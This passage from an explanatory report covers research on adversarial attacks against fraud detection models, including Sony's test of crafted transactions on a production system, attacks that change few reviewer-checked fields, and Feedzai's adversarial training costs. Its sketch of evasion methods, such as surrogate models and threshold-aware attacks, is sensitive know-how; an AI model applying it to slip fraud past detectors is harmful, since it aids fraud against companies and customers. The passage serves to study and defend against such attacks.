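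Lunghi and colleagues are now studying classifiers that learn mainly from features an attacker can't control or doesn't know. This could make a model like the neural network behave more like the forest. But the poisoning experiments show that a fraudster can gradually change a customer's history without controlling it directly. So a company would also need to keep suspicious payments out of that history, at least until the customer has had time to report them.

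### Sony's test on a production system

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had built themselves. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) also tested a fraud detection system in everyday use, which accepts some transactions automatically and sends others to human reviewers. The researchers worked at Sony and did not disclose what the system protects.

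They first developed their attacks on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the rejected applications as fraud. Their XGBoost model correctly flagged 82 such applications in the test data. Standard attacks designed for image models failed in all 82 cases because they stopped as soon as the estimated risk fell below 50%, while the model flagged any application above 19.2%. Adjusted versions of the attacks fooled the model every time.

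The researchers also tried to avoid changing fields that human reviewers were likely to check. They assumed that reviewers would look at 10 of the 20 fields. One attack initially changed an average of about seven of those 10 per application, and a modified version changed fewer than three. In one case, changing only the stated status of the applicant's checking account turned a rejection into an approval. A lender could expose that change by asking for a bank statement. No human reviewers took part in the test, so it is unclear how many altered applications they would have noticed.

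The researchers built a surrogate model of the production system, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted them. The system gave 35 of these a lower risk score than the originals. It accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) automatically, without human review. With only 44 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 27%.

The production test is more relevant to real companies than the perfect success rate on the loan data, and it suggests that an attack can become much less effective when it moves from the surrogate to the real system. The test still gave the attacker an unusual advantage, because it assumed access to the training data. Reviewers may also have stopped some or all of the other 38 transactions, but the paper doesn't report what happened to them. As with the overdrafts at BGL BNP Paribas, reviewers can't stop transactions that the system never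 sends them.

In *Foe for Fraud*, the 2025 study of card fraud models, payments crafted using one type of model also affected other types, which is further evidence that attacks can carry over between models. But these were laboratory models, and the study doesn't show how often such payments would pass a real company's full set of checks.

### The price of adversarial training at Feedzai

In Melo's 2023 paper, Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, tested adversarial training on real card payments. The training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when there were no attacks.

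A company can use these figures to estimate roughly when the training is worthwhile. If it loses 7% on ordinary fraud and gains 30% on crafted fraud, it breaks even when crafted payments make up about 19% of all fraud, assuming each case costs the same. With a smaller loss on ordinary fraud, the break-even share would be lower. However, companies rarely know what share of fraud is crafted, because they are least likely to have identified the crafted payments that succeed.
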